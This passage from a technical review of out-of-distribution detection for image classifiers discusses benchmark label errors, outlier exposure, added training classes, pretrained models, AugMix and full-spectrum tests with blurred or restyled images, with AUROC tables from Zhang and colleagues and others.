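If a detector's true AUROC is 95% and 10% of the OOD test images are mislabelled (c = 10%), its measured AUROC is 90.5%. FPR95 changes more, because the detector accepts about 95% of the mislabelled images. A true FPR95 of 20% is measured as 27.5%. The mislabelled images would lower a perfect detector's scores and improve the scores of a detector that wrongly rejected the mislabelled dogs.

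Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein picked the images in NINCO, short for "no ImageNet class objects", by hand to keep out ImageNet classes. If label errors caused most of the near-OOD drop, detectors should do much better on NINCO than on SSB-hard, whose images received less individual checking. *Activation Matters* reports 85.10% on NINCO and 83.96% on SSB-hard, a difference of about one point. Mislabelling alone could explain ASH's fall from 95.74% to 78.17% only if 38% of the near-OOD images showed ImageNet classes.

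Some images are not clearly in or out of distribution, such as a photograph that contains both a familiar object and a new one. Dietterich and Guyer expect the familiar object to produce a high logit and hide the new one. They suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately.

### Training on outliers and extra classes

All the explanations so far suggest that a better score on the same network can only help so much, and that the network has to learn something else. Outlier exposure does this with a collection of OOD training images. It adds a second term to the usual loss:

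loss = (cross-entropy on ID images) + α · (cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the predictions on outliers).

The second term is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, so the classifier learns to be uncertain about the outliers. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training.

| ID dataset | Ordinary training with MSP, near / far | Outlier exposure, near / far |
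|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03% / 90.73% | 94.82% / 96.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27% / 77.76% | 88.30% / 81.41% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34% / 90.13% | 84.84% / 89.02% |

Outlier exposure improves near-OOD detection on CIFAR by seven to eight points, the largest gains in the study by Zhang and colleagues. They attribute the CIFAR-100 result to the outliers, which come from ImageNet classes and resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. The outliers share no classes with Tiny ImageNet, but the photographs are similar in style. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure helps only slightly with near-OOD images and makes detection of far-OOD images slightly worse.

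Li and colleagues show in a small experiment that detection depends on the outliers used in training. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an explicit "unknown" class. The network recognised bottles and cans as unknown, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the unknown class.

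Outlier exposure may also make NAC less effective, because NAC can give high coverage to inputs with a nearly uniform softmax. If training succeeds in making the softmax uniform on outliers, their coverage could rise, making them harder to distinguish from in-distribution inputs.

Dietterich and Guyer changed what the network learned by adding labelled classes, instead of outliers, to the training data. They picked ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten others as new, then trained one network on the ten known classes and another on those ten plus the remaining 80. For both networks, they used the maximum logit over the ten known classes as the score. The extra classes raised AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%.

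The second network's features were more specialised. Most features in the first network were active on 30% to 50% of known images, while many in the second were active much less often, and five were active on at most 2%. More specialised features give any detector more information to use, but the Mahalanobis detector still scored only 58.8% with them. The test also favours the detectors, because CIFAR-100 groups its classes into families such as fish and trees, and most of the new classes probably shared a family with some of the extra 80.

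Large pretrained models extend the same idea. Zhang and colleagues kept DINOv2's features fixed and trained only a linear classifier. It detected both near-OOD and far-OOD data better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same design. With CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, far-OOD detection improved clearly but near-OOD results were mixed. Models trained on so much data have probably already seen many of the "new" classes, which may explain part of the gain. Li and colleagues, who tested 54 models, agree that scale helps but found that near-OOD features improve extremely slowly.

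More ID data does not help every method. One popular approach estimates uncertainty about a network's weights, for example by training several networks and comparing them. Li and colleagues note that this uncertainty shrinks as ID data increases, and that with unlimited data it would vanish even for classes absent from the training data. In their test with airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training set grew.

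Data augmentation requires fewer resources than any of these. AugMix trains the classifier on distorted mixtures of each training image, keeping the original label. On ImageNet, it raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 78.17% to 82.16%, but raised MSP's only from 76.02% to 77.49%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images make the network rely less on accidental cues, such as fine-grained pixel patterns, that OOD images may share.

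### Blurred and restyled images of known classes

Outlier exposure can lower a classifier's accuracy on covariate-shifted images, an effect that ordinary OOD benchmarks do not measure. In Li and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, the drop was more than 10%. Training a network to assign low confidence to a wide range of unusual images also lowers its confidence on unusual images of the classes it was trained to recognize.

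Full-spectrum tests add covariate-shifted images to the ID test set to check how the detector handles them. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues use three sources: 10,000 images with corruptions such as blur and noise at five levels of severity, a set of drawings and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. The OOD images are the same as before.

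| Method | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 60.79% | 85.23% | 72.32% |
| GradNorm | 72.96% | 62.70% | 90.25% | 83.49% |
| SHE | 73.78% | 61.21% | 90.92% | 83.04% |
| *Activation Matters* | 84.53% | 78.90% | 96.43% | 94.35% |

Most detectors lose more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC when the ID set includes shifted images, such as blurred or restyled images of known classes, alongside the ordinary ImageNet images. This drop understates the problem because AUROC on a mixed ID set is the weighted average of the AUROCs on its parts, and the ordinary images raise that average. MSP's near-OOD AUROC is 76.02% on the ordinary images and 60.79% on the mixed set. If about half of the ID images are shifted, its AUROC on those images alone is about 2 × 60.79 − 76.02 = 45.6%. MSP would then give a shifted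 image of a known class a lower confidence score than an image of an unknown class more than half the time.

Zhang and colleagues consider this a serious fault, since a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurry dog something new. But there is a case for the detectors. The classifier's accuracy falls from 76.18% on ordinary ImageNet images to 54.35% on the mixed set, which implies that it classifies only about one in three of the shifted images correctly. A warning about many of them would help someone who wants to know when to distrust the classifier, but not someone who wants to find new kinds of object. A single score cannot serve both purposes well, and reports of "OOD detection" often don't specify which one is meant.

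Better training also helps a little here. AugMix raises SHE's full-spectrum AUROC from 61.21% to 69.66% on near-OOD data but leaves it at 83% on far-OOD data. MOS, a training method that first sorts images into broad groups of classes, had the smallest drop in Zhang and colleagues' near-OOD comparison, from 72.85% to 66.17%.

In medicine, even a change of scanner can cause a covariate shift. *OpenMIBOOD* applies the full-spectrum idea to tissue slides, endoscopy and brain scans, using 14 datasets and 24 post-hoc detectors. It found that a detector chosen for its results on natural photographs would probably be a poor choice for medical images.

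Neuron coverage seems especially prone to this problem when it includes shallow layers. Liu and colleagues present the use of shallow and deep layers as a strength because it lets NAC respond to both covariate and semantic shifts, but responding to both is a fault in a full-spectrum test. The next table gives invented coverages for three images in a four-block network.

| Image | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
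|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 3.80 |
| Blurred dog | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 3.42 |
| Clear photograph of a new animal | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 3.60 |

Any threshold that accepts the blurred dog also accepts the new animal. The last block alone ranks them correctly, but in the sum, the change in appearance outweighs the change in content. Liu and colleagues used restyled images to rank models but did not test whether NAC-UE accepts them, so how often this happens in practice is still unknown.

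On ImageNet, leaving out the early blocks would be a reasonable precaution, since they add less than a point to NAC's far-OOD AUROC. On CIFAR-100, NAC needs them because it barely works with the last block alone. Leaving them out also wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because blur weakens the features that deep layers compute too. The maximum logit uses only the end of the network, yet its AUROC for separating known classes from new ones fell from 67.1% to 54.0% when Dietterich and Guyer heavily blurred the objects in the known-class images and kept the new-class images clear.
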